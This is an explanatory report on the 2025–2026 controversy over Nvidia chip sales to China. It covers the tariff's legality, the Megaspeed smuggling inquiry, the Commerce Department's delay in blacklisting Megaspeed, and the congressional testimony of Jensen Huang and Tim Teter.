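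The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports. Wyden and Neal's most original argument is that Trump has done so anyway, by making Nvidia bring the chips into the United States and calling the charge an import tariff. They say Congress wrote Section 232 to protect the country from dangerous imports, and Trump has used it to take a share of sales to China.

The dates support their case. The senators' letter of 12 December 2025 already refers to an announced 25 per cent fee on H200 sales, but Lutnick did not send Trump the report recommending a 25 per cent tariff until 22 December. The administration seems to have chosen the figure before it found a legal basis for it.

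Trump's stated reasons also fit the tariff badly. In his proclamation, he says the United States depends on foreign factories and fully makes only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. Taxing chips on their way to China seems unlikely to change that, because chips for most American uses are exempt.

The administration can reply that the tariff is due when the chips enter the country, whether or not they leave. But courts don't always accept the government's name for a charge. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports that the government had defended as a fee for services. That case involved a charge on goods leaving the country, so it doesn't settle this one, but Wyden and Neal have a serious argument.

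Nvidia would be the most obvious company to challenge it in court, since Nvidia has to pay. But Nvidia also lobbied for the sales, and suing would put them at risk.

If a court struck down the tariff, the licences would probably remain valid, because BIS issues them under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law also forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application, which may be why the administration collects its money at customs.

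### Why a licensed sale is not smuggling

On 8 December 2025, hours before Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network smuggling H200s into the country. The smugglers were breaking the law because they had no licence. Under the new policy, a company that obtained one could legally sell the same chip to China.

An approved H200 may pose the same risk to the United States as a smuggled one, since both work equally well. But if officials knowingly approve a bad sale, the remedy is political. Congress can question them, change the law or take away their power to grant licences. A prosecutor can't charge Nvidia with smuggling for a sale that the government honestly and lawfully allowed.

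A licence covers only the sale it describes. If Nvidia lied to BIS about a buyer, it could still face charges. If Tencent bought chips legally and passed them to a company on the Entity List without permission, that would be diversion. Mast's committee says some of Nvidia's applications proposed using "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to handle sales to Chinese companies. The committee has not shown that any of these firms smuggled a chip, but BIS would have good reason to refuse to license sales through them.

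Chips that reach China without a licence remain illegal even if nobody takes them back. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that BIS guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that any company without a licence should report its own violation. The suspicions about Megaspeed and Super Micro also concern chips that may have reached China without permission, so the approvals Bacon asked about can't account for those chips.

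## Did the Commerce Department knowingly let restricted chips reach China?

Some chips could lawfully go to China under licence, but smugglers took others there, and several senators wanted to know whether the Commerce Department had deliberately ignored the smuggling. By 6 December 2026 there was good evidence that Commerce had suspected Megaspeed long before adding it to the Entity List, and that other departments had wanted Commerce to act sooner. No public evidence showed that a Commerce official knew restricted chips were on their way to China and decided to let them go.

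### Kennedy's question and how it changed

Senator John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, asked the question most persistently. On 22 November, the day before Nvidia reinstated Huang, he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that Commerce "appears" to have let the Chinese Communist Party get around the rules on selling the best chips. He stressed the word "appears", Hanson reported. Kennedy's only other explanation was that officials "didn't know what they were doing".

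Kennedy was describing two very different failings. Officials who deliberately let China get around the controls have betrayed their office and may have committed crimes, while those who didn't know what they were doing are merely bad at their jobs. *Sen. Kennedy Wonders If Commerce Dept. 'Knowingly Allowed' China* (Camp, 2026) covered the interview that afternoon, but its headline mentioned only the deliberate failing.

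On 1 December, after learning that Howard Lutnick had pulled out of a Senate hearing, Kennedy told reporters that there was "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the controls. He also said, "I'm not making any accusations." This was a milder charge than knowingly letting chips through, since a department can fail to enforce a rule because it is short of staff.

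He sounded angrier on CNN on 6 December. It appeared to him that the department "was leaking like a sieve", and he called the number of Nvidia chips that had reached China "massive" (Francis, 2026, *GOP Senator Warns of Worrying Leaks to Hostile Nation*). But he also invited Lutnick to correct him and said, "I hope I'm wrong."

Over those two weeks, Kennedy grew more certain that many chips had reached China, but he was no more certain of the reason. Hanson noted on 1 December that Kennedy had presented no specific evidence that Commerce knowingly let chips reach China. Kennedy also gave no such evidence in the CNN remarks that Francis quoted, and he did not say how many chips were involved.

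Kennedy also compared Lutnick unfavourably with Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's commerce secretary, whom he called "very tough" on chips. But Megaspeed began its $4.8 billion of purchases in June 2024, about seven months before Raimondo left office.

### What "knowingly" would mean

To show that Commerce knowingly allowed chips into China, Kennedy would need to establish three things:

1. Officials had information that restricted chips were going there.
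2. They had the power to stop it.
3. They chose not to, and did not have a good reason such as protecting an investigation.

For the department to have knowingly let the chips through, the officials who knew about the smuggling would also have to be the ones with the authority to act on it. An agent may know a great deal about a smuggler but have no authority to blacklist anyone, and the secretary, who has that authority, may never have seen the agent's file.

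The hardest part is deciding how much an agent must know to have knowingly let chips through. An agent who does nothing after learning that 500 chips are on Friday's flight to Shenzhen has knowingly let them go. That isn't true of an agent who opens an inquiry after hearing that a Malaysian warehouse looks odd, even if the chips later turn up in Shenzhen.

American export regulations offer a useful standard for the cases in between. They define a company's "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is happening, and allow the government to infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks quoted the definition in a letter to Lutnick on 23 March 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The rule applies to exporters, but it seems fair to hold the people who enforce it to the same standard. An official who stopped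 asking questions for fear of the answers would then count as knowing.

The answer also depends on what critics mean by chips "reaching" China. On 16 November, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of refusing to close "a well-known loophole" that lets Chinese companies train AI models on American chips held by companies overseas, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). If the loophole is well known, officials know about it, but the rules permit its use. Her complaint is therefore about policy and does not prove that officials ignored smuggling.

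### What Commerce knew about Megaspeed

A joint statement by Commerce and Justice, published on 17 November, gives the government's account of the Megaspeed inquiry (Department of Justice, 2026). According to the statement, Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

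Commerce therefore suspected Megaspeed while the company was still buying chips. At least four months passed between the opening of the inquiry and the request for Nvidia's records, and Megaspeed was free to order more throughout. This is some of the best evidence for the claim that Commerce allowed a diversion.

It is still only evidence of suspicion. Investigators sometimes let a suspect keep trading to see where the goods go. They may also hesitate to cut off a company that could turn out to be running ordinary data centres. The 2024 inquiry also spanned two administrations, and the change could have slowed it without anyone intending that.

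The two departments did not disclose what the inspectors found in June 2025, though their findings would help answer this question more than anything now public. If the inspectors could account for the chips, Commerce had a reasonable excuse for not blacklisting Megaspeed immediately. If thousands of chips were missing, Commerce knew by that summer that something was badly wrong, and it would struggle to explain why it waited another 17 months.

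The New York Times reported that Alice Huang arranged a $2 billion purchase around June 2025, close to when Nvidia stopped selling to her company, Megaspeed. The order may have gone through just before the cutoff, or Megaspeed may have bought the chips from a server maker, since investigators had asked about indirect sales as well as direct ones. Nvidia's sales records should show which, and investigators have asked for them.

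Nvidia's explanation is incomplete. It has said that investigation "debunked" the diversion allegations in 2025, but it gave up a customer worth billions of dollars that same year. It may have done so out of caution while the government was asking questions, which would have somewhat reduced the damage that Commerce's slowness could do.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press on 15 November that Alice Huang had left the company on 30 August 2025 and no longer had any role there, and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Chinese-language news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that inquiries in the United States and Singapore were continuing on 24 November. Prosecutors had announced no charges against the company.

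### Did Nvidia's lawyer stop the inquiry?

In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents working on the Megaspeed case to ask about it. Companies often talk to investigators about matters that involve them, but Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact the agents, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Kessler was the agents' boss, and they were alarmed to see his name.

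The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Some officials still thought that his contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause, and the agents' work stopped in late 2025.

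Cantwell presented this as Commerce suspending its investigation after hearing from Nvidia, "enabling Megaspeed to continue to acquire advanced AI chips". The dates don't support the claim that Megaspeed could keep acquiring chips, at least from Nvidia, which had stopped selling to it in June, two months before Teter's email. Megaspeed could have bought chips from another supplier, but no such purchase is public.

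The transfer to the Justice Department also doesn't look like an attempt to bury the case. Only that department can prosecute, so the move put Megaspeed at greater risk. The Times's sources said officials transferred the investigation to protect it from the problem Kessler had created. If that is right, officials responded to possible interference roughly as they should have.

Kessler's dealings with Nvidia are harder to excuse. After Teter called him, investigators were told to clear their contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and Commerce has not revealed who gave that instruction, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). YAC News is a little-known outlet, so its report needs corroboration. If the report is right, a political appointee who was already talking to Nvidia's lawyer controlled the agents' contact with the company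 whose records they needed. He might have wanted to keep contacts orderly or to learn what Nvidia would be asked before Nvidia did, and the instruction is consistent with both.

In a letter of 11 November, published on the Senate Banking Committee website, Warren and Chris Coons asked the government to preserve all records of another reported call, in which Teter reportedly raised with Kessler the detention of a Megaspeed executive by Singapore. Singapore asked the United States for assistance in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Washington Post reporting cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Megaspeed case was moving from Commerce to the Justice Department at about that time, so Commerce may not have been the department responsible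 for the limited response.

A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules". Commerce officials also denied that Kessler had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case, 黃 reported. On 17 November, Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement that they said was meant to correct "inaccurate information", but it did not mention Teter's email.

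If the reports are accurate, Nvidia had more access to the head of BIS than a company should have while the agency is questioning it. Congress has good reason to pursue that. But Kessler could have given Nvidia improper access without knowing where Megaspeed's chips were.

### Who kept Megaspeed off the Entity List?

The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is stronger evidence against Commerce. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted to blacklist the company for months, according to Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said, and suggested reporters ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

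Cabinet secretaries rarely blame each other on television. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Bessent had already confronted Lutnick privately over Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room. If that is true, Lutnick can't claim that nobody senior had told him about the concern.

Commerce also had the power to act. BIS can list a company that poses a significant risk of becoming involved in diversion, without proving that it has diverted anything. It can also tell suppliers in a private letter that they need a licence to sell to a particular customer, so Commerce could have acted even if it wanted secrecy.

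The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that its members come from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with Treasury joining where appropriate. Bessent's claim that only Commerce could impose the restrictions, reported in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026), is therefore too simple.

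Under BIS's regulations, the committee can add a company by majority vote. If Treasury took part, Treasury, State and Defense had three of the five votes. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, which is probably what Bessent meant by the pen. A determined chair can keep an item off the agenda for a long time, but the other departments could presumably have pressed for a vote or taken the dispute to more senior officials. The committee's records would show whether they did, and whether Commerce voted no, asked for more evidence or never brought the matter up.

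Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cited sources who said that Trump had three times approved action to curb the flow of Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick had stalled. People who leak about cabinet quarrels usually favour one side, so this account needs confirming. Trump came close to confirming part of it on 16 November when he said, while defending Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

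That makes it likely that Lutnick or his department did delay, but it doesn't explain why. The most defensible explanation is a criminal investigation. Putting a company on a public blacklist alerts its managers that the government is pursuing them, and they may destroy evidence. The Justice Department had asked Commerce to pause its own work, so officials could reasonably have thought they should not change the list either.

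This explanation has problems. Bessent and his allies wanted to list Megaspeed anyway, and they would surely have dropped the idea if prosecutors had told them it would ruin a case. Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that the government was interested in it, because agents had visited and questioned its chief executive. Commerce and Justice could also have said in their joint statement that the criminal case was the reason for the delay, but they didn't.

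Officials may instead have been trying not to annoy China. Trump visited China in May 2026 and met Xi Jinping again in September, and a third meeting was due in November. Nobody has produced a document showing that Commerce held back because of these meetings. If it did, it chose to leave a suspected smuggler alone for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and it would start to seem fair to say that it knowingly let restricted chips reach China.

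### The listing of 23 November

Ten days after Bessent's interview, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The restrictions apply to anything that US export rules cover. BIS also listed "7Road International" as another name for two of the Megaspeed companies, which makes it harder for them to order under that old name.

The listing doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted anything, but critics can fairly ask what BIS learned in November that it hadn't known in the spring. BIS announced no new discovery, and the most obvious change was that newspapers had made Megaspeed famous. If the risk was significant on 23 November, it had probably been significant for months.

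One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS had already approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba. The agency could argue that licensed sales come with conditions that Apex's purchases lacked. Still, it is odd to trust a company with that many chips and treat its subsidiary as a diversion risk.

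The harm done by the delay depends on how much Megaspeed bought after June 2025, and no figures for that period are public. An earlier listing would have stopped every American supplier, including those that sell finished servers, while Nvidia's "no sell" list covered only Nvidia's own business. Each month of delay may have put more chips within China's reach if Megaspeed kept buying through other companies, but the delay mattered less if Megaspeed bought little after losing Nvidia, its main source of chips.

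Bessent's account is useful on the delay but less reliable on the rules. In the CNBC interview he said Trump had made it clear that China "should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s", according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). But Trump had agreed to let China buy the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Bessent may have meant chips of a newer generation. Besides blaming Commerce, he asked, "Did Nvidia know their client?" and said anyone at Nvidia responsible for chips leaking to China should answer for it, according to Stanciuc's *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China* (2026).

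### The memo to Lutnick

In *Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair*, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on 10 November that Lutnick was among those warned, in a highly classified memo, about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Public Trust Tracker's timeline cites New York Times reporting that Marco Rubio oversaw the drafting and that the memo went to senior officials before Trump's trip to China in May 2026. Curi and Caputo also noted that Commerce cleared advanced chip sales in May.

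Political Wire's *Commerce Received National Security Warning On Nvidia* (2026) quotes Axios as saying that the warning raised questions about how Commerce had weighed the security risks of those sales. It does raise them, because BIS relies on Nvidia to describe its Chinese customers accurately, and a secretary who learned that a suspected spy was close to Nvidia's chief executive ought to have wondered whether relying on the company was still wise.

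But the memo is weak evidence that Lutnick let smuggling continue. As reported, it concerned a relationship rather than a shipment. By May 2026, Nvidia had not sold to Megaspeed for almost a year, and Alice Huang had left the company, if Megaspeed's account is right. Lutnick therefore had no Nvidia sales to Megaspeed to stop. He could still have pushed to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, and the memo makes it harder to understand why he apparently didn't.

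The public doesn't know whether Lutnick read the memo, whether it mentioned Megaspeed, or whether it reached him before his department cleared the May sales. Warren and Coons asked the government to preserve it along with other records. Agencies generally track who handles such sensitive documents, so investigators should be able to find out.

### Smugglers who deceived the government

A good deal of evidence supports Kennedy's other possibility, that Commerce didn't know what it was doing. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server company Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send about $510 million of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors say the group used shell companies and overseas fronts to hide where the servers were going.

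In their letter that month, Warren and Banks treated the alleged scheme as deliberate evasion of existing rules, writing that it "was not a gap in the rules". If they and the prosecutors are right, the case counts against the idea that officials knowingly let those servers through, because smugglers have little need to deceive officials who are willing to help them. Commerce may still have been careless to miss half a billion dollars' worth of servers.

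The senators argued that by the spring of 2025 there were clear signs that restricted chips were reaching China. Singapore was already investigating possible chip diversion. Malaysia's imports of the kind of processors used for AI had risen by more than 3,000 per cent in a year. Chinese engineers had arrived in Malaysia carrying hard drives. The Financial Times later estimated that at least $1 billion of advanced processors had entered China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls.

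These signs vary in strength. The huge rise in Malaysian imports might reflect a real boom in data centres. The engineers were more likely bringing data to chips in Malaysia than taking chips home, a use of overseas computing that Cantwell calls a loophole. The investigation in Singapore and the $1 billion estimate are more worrying. Together they gave Commerce good reason to believe that somebody was smuggling chips, but not enough information to know which customer was responsible. Officials who know that much and make few checks are negligent, and their negligence looks more deliberate the longer it continues.

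After the letter, Commerce could less credibly claim ignorance. Warren and Banks asked Lutnick to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in South-East Asia. They wanted BIS to visit the buyers in person before renewing any licences, and wanted future buyers in the region to accept outside audits. Commerce cleared more sales to China in May, so it evidently chose to keep licensing chips despite a specific warning from senators of both parties. Whether that was reckless depends partly on how carefully it checked the buyers.

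Nvidia had encouraged officials not to worry about diversion. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang told reporters in May 2025. He said Nvidia's large Blackwell systems weighed nearly two tons, too heavy for a person to carry away, and that customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying. The senators replied that reporting available at the time contradicted him and asked Commerce to find out whether such assurances had influenced its licensing decisions.

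Huang spoke in the same month that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. He may not have known about the request, but within weeks Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Whatever Lutnick thought of Huang's assurance, the agents working on Megaspeed evidently didn't think it settled the question.

The administration has also prosecuted smugglers. In a joint statement, Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under Trump, with alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. They also said Commerce's penalties in export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, though a few large settlements can produce an increase like that. A government that wanted China to have smuggled chips would be unlikely to bring so many cases. But the figures don't rule out that it was lenient with one very large customer of a company the president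 liked.

### The gap that Commerce closed in May 2026

Some chips may have gone to Chinese companies because the rules were unclear. On 31 May 2026, Commerce unexpectedly issued guidance meant to close a potential loophole that may have led American companies to export their most advanced chips to overseas units of Chinese firms, Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters the next day.

The gap might have let a Chinese internet company that was barred from importing Nvidia's best chips open a subsidiary in Malaysia and order them there. The supplier would have seen a Malaysian buyer and address, decided that it needed no licence, and shipped the chips. The Chinese company would then have controlled chips that the United States meant to keep from it, without anyone forging a document or hiding a server.

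On 1 June, Warren and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, attacked the administration over the guidance. Warren said the administration's failure to update the rules over a year and a half "may have inadvertently allowed" advanced chips to flow to companies headquartered in China. She was Lutnick's most persistent critic in the Senate, but at that point she was accusing him of mismanagement rather than of knowingly letting the chips through. Five months later, after the reports about Alice Huang, she and Coons wrote that officials had reportedly been aware of concerns about Megaspeed and had not moved to block its supply.

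The May guidance dealt with Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in general, while the November letter dealt with one company that agents had been investigating since 2024. Commerce could have been careless about subsidiaries in general and deliberately slow to act on that company, so she was not contradicting herself.

Kessler seems to have believed that the law had always covered such exports, because he told the House in July that companies without a licence should report their own violations. If it did, Commerce had left exporters unsure about an existing rule for months or years, which is poor administration but not a secret favour to China.

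Knowing when officials noticed the gap would help test Kennedy's suspicion. Closing it within weeks would suggest they had simply missed it, while leaving it open for a year after somebody pointed it out would fit his suspicion much better. Commerce did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the senators' criticism.

The Banking Committee had not yet questioned Lutnick about any of this by 6 December, but he was due to testify later that month. The joint statement attributes the Megaspeed investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under his leadership, though the department opened it before he took office. He could strengthen his case by explaining what the inspectors found in June 2025, how Commerce voted on listing Megaspeed, and whether the Justice Department had asked the department to wait.

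Kennedy said on 6 December that perhaps Bessent and Rubio should have the authority to enforce export controls if Commerce "isn't going to do it or can't do it". Moving enforcement would make sense if Lutnick has been protecting Nvidia. It would do less to stop smugglers with convincing paperwork, because Treasury's inspectors would have to detect the same shell companies.

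## What did Huang tell the House and the Senate?

In June 2026, months before the affair became public, Huang declined to testify at a Senate hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). In December he answered lawmakers' questions under oath, first in private with House members on the 1st and then in public before the Senate Banking Committee on the 3rd. On the 2nd, the House questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whose account didn't always match Huang's.

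### Huang's closed interview

Brian Mast's Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar's select committee on China ran the first session together. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that four lawmakers questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours. That night Mast's committee posted a summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). The two chairmen published a redacted transcript on 4 December.

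The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 times that Huang said "I do not recall" and 122 times that he said "I don't know", about one such answer per page. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reported that one questioner asked whether he had a memory disorder.

Huang couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. Lawyers tell witnesses not to guess, and anyone would have forgotten some details of several years' business. But the committee pointed out that Huang had had 27 days to prepare, and he could have asked his staff for any numbers he didn't know. Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons had published a figure of $4.8 billion for Megaspeed's purchases almost three weeks before the interview.

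He was much more certain about what Alice Huang had not done. He testified that she never urged him to oppose tighter export controls, to lobby Trump for chip sales to China, or to tell her what he and the president had discussed. He also said he never asked her or her husband, who reportedly has significant ties to the Chinese government, to connect him with Chinese officials. This testimony counts against Coons's suggestion that the affair and Nvidia's push for sales were connected, but it will be hard to check using Huang's messages because he routinely deletes them.

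The committee's summary is less reliable than the transcript. According to the summary, Alice Huang had unmonitored access to Jensen Huang's phone and computer in China at least once, and the devices held sensitive company information. The most he said in the transcript was that he had probably once fallen asleep near her with his devices in the room. When the committee published the transcript, it said only that she "could have had" access.

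The summary also says that Huang was unaware of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology, while the committee's later guide to the transcript says he did not recall whether he was aware of it. Either answer is surprising from the head of Nvidia, but the first would be easier to disprove, since a single old email could show that he knew.

### Tim Teter's account

The same two committees questioned Teter for nine hours on 2 December. He testified under oath before the chairmen and ranking members of both, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). His transcript came out on 7 December.

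Much of the interview concerned Teter's contact with the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, which had alarmed the agents on the case. Teter said it began in 2025, when he learned by email that Huang and other senior Nvidia executives had met a lawyer for Megaspeed to discuss Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. She was at the meeting too, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

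He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days. Soon after, he told Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about Nvidia's "strange issue", and Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, also told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS, which was investigating Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). He may have had little to tell, given the agents' reply, and Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that the government was interested in it. Still, a supplier that suspected its customer of smuggling would normally keep such conversations to itself.

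Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility". Nvidia had its own reasons to find out why a customer worth billions was in trouble with the police, so his answer isn't evidence of a favour, but Huang's own general counsel was unwilling to rule one out. Teter added that he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him.

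He also revealed how the government and Nvidia had worked out the terms for selling H200s to China. In early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions. Teter forwarded them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into a single position. At Kessler's request, he then presented it on a call with several government agencies.

Officials often show draft rules to the businesses they will affect, and a sale can't go ahead unless the buyer accepts the conditions. But these conditions were meant to protect the United States from misuse by the buyers themselves. The Chinese companies also asked for permission to have Maginfra and New Matrix build the chips into computers. New Matrix is the Beijing firm whose registered office turned out to be an empty shell.

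When asked about reports that the two firms might be fronts for smugglers, Teter questioned whether diversion within China mattered. It matters a good deal under the licensing policy, which lets BIS approve Tencent but refuse a Chinese military laboratory. If it didn't matter where the chips went once they reached China, BIS would have little reason to vet the buyers.

### Where Huang and Teter disagreed

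Mast told reporters that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Wang (2026), in *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*, wrote that the committee's summary showed apparent contradictions on several issues. The two summaries don't explicitly list contradictions, but they and the members' remarks to reporters suggest three.

The most important dispute was over who was responsible for obeying export controls. Huang testified repeatedly that Teter ran export compliance and the checks on customers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had told them that "it really wasn't him" and had described a group of about 52 people whose reporting lines were unclear. Meeks concluded that nobody was really in charge.

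Meeks was speaking from memory, but Nvidia's search for a chief compliance officer, which it announced only in November, suggests that he was at least partly right. Teter was involved, though, since he says he gave the order to stop selling to Megaspeed. Huang had about 60 people reporting directly to him, so each man may have assumed that the other was watching.

They also gave different accounts of that order. Huang told the House that he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and that he didn't know why. Teter said he told Huang "right away". Both can be true if Teter told him soon after giving the order. It is harder to believe that Huang never learned the reason. Teter gave the order after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia inspect its facilities in Malaysia, and a chief executive who hears that his company has dropped one of its largest customers would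 usually ask why.

The third disagreement is about a job request that Jensen Huang left out. Teter testified that Alice Huang sought a job in government affairs at Nvidia in May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing. The committee's first summary says she approached a group of Nvidia employees, but its guide to the transcript says she asked Jensen Huang. Meeks said Jensen Huang had told Teter about the request, and he recalled, without certainty, that Teter had advised against it. Alice Huang did not get the job.

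Meeks found it "incredible" that Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned this the day before. It may have been more than an omission, depending on what the lawmakers had asked him. But the request shows that Alice Huang was still in touch with Nvidia months after Jensen Huang says the relationship ended, and after she had left Megaspeed. It came the same month that Marco Rubio reportedly briefed Trump about the affair. If she was working for Chinese intelligence, as US officials allege and China denies, the job would have given her a reason to talk to Nvidia every day about its dealings with governments.

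### When did Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed?

Teter's evidence also conflicts with the government's. The Commerce and Justice departments said in November that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Teter said that he gave the order in October 2025 and that Nvidia had not told the government in June that Megaspeed was on the list.

The date bears on whether Commerce's slowness did any harm. Senator Maria Cantwell charged that Megaspeed kept acquiring chips after Teter emailed the Commerce agents in August, and the June date was the best answer to that charge. If the October date is right, Megaspeed could have gone on buying from Nvidia for weeks after the email. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an informal halt in June that Nvidia made official in the autumn. Nvidia's invoices for those four months would show whether it shipped anything.

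The list also had a major weakness. Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for data centres. Teter said Nvidia doesn't automatically tell the computer makers when it adds a company to the list. A server maker could therefore have kept supplying Megaspeed without knowing that Nvidia had refused to.

### The Senate hearing

The Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December lasted about three hours. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, presided, and Huang testified under oath again. The whole session is on video, and Hendrix (2026) published a machine-made transcript the same day, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Each senator had six minutes, one more than usual, which leaves little time to get a clear answer from a witness who speaks at length.

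Scott opened by saying that national security had been jeopardised and "is still being jeopardized". He told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew", and demanded that Nvidia preserve every relevant record. Huang apologised for falling short of the standards Nvidia expects of its staff. He said he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

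Warren said the affair mattered less than how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him. She accused him of lying about smuggling, the danger of China's military getting Nvidia's chips, his count of Megaspeed's chips, and his relationship with Alice Huang. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) has the text of her statement.

One of Warren's weaker charges was that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", including to Chinese military companies. She was counting approved sales as completed ones. The licensing records that Mast published cover approvals, not deliveries, and include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

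Her claim about Megaspeed was better supported. By her account, Huang had said that he counted all of its chips, and some have since reportedly turned up in a data centre project in Shanghai. Teter's evidence makes a complete count hard to believe, at least by October 2025, because Megaspeed was keeping Nvidia out of its Malaysian facilities. Huang had told the House that Nvidia's site visits found nothing to support the smuggling claims. That may well be true, but the visits could not rule out smuggling in the buildings that Nvidia could not enter.

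Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had ever questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. As far as he knew, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records either. Attorney General Todd Blanche had left open whether investigators had interviewed Huang before telling Trump there was no evidence that he was a security risk. It seems that they had at least not asked him about smuggling.

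### What Huang now says about smuggling

In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath in the House on 1 December 2026, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. He called smuggling a "complex problem" but wouldn't say whether he stood by his earlier statement. When lawmakers pressed him, he pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures.

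Two days later Scott asked him whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," Huang answered. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement.

By the time Huang conceded this, the Justice Department had been saying it in court for months. Prosecutors had charged people connected with Super Micro in March.

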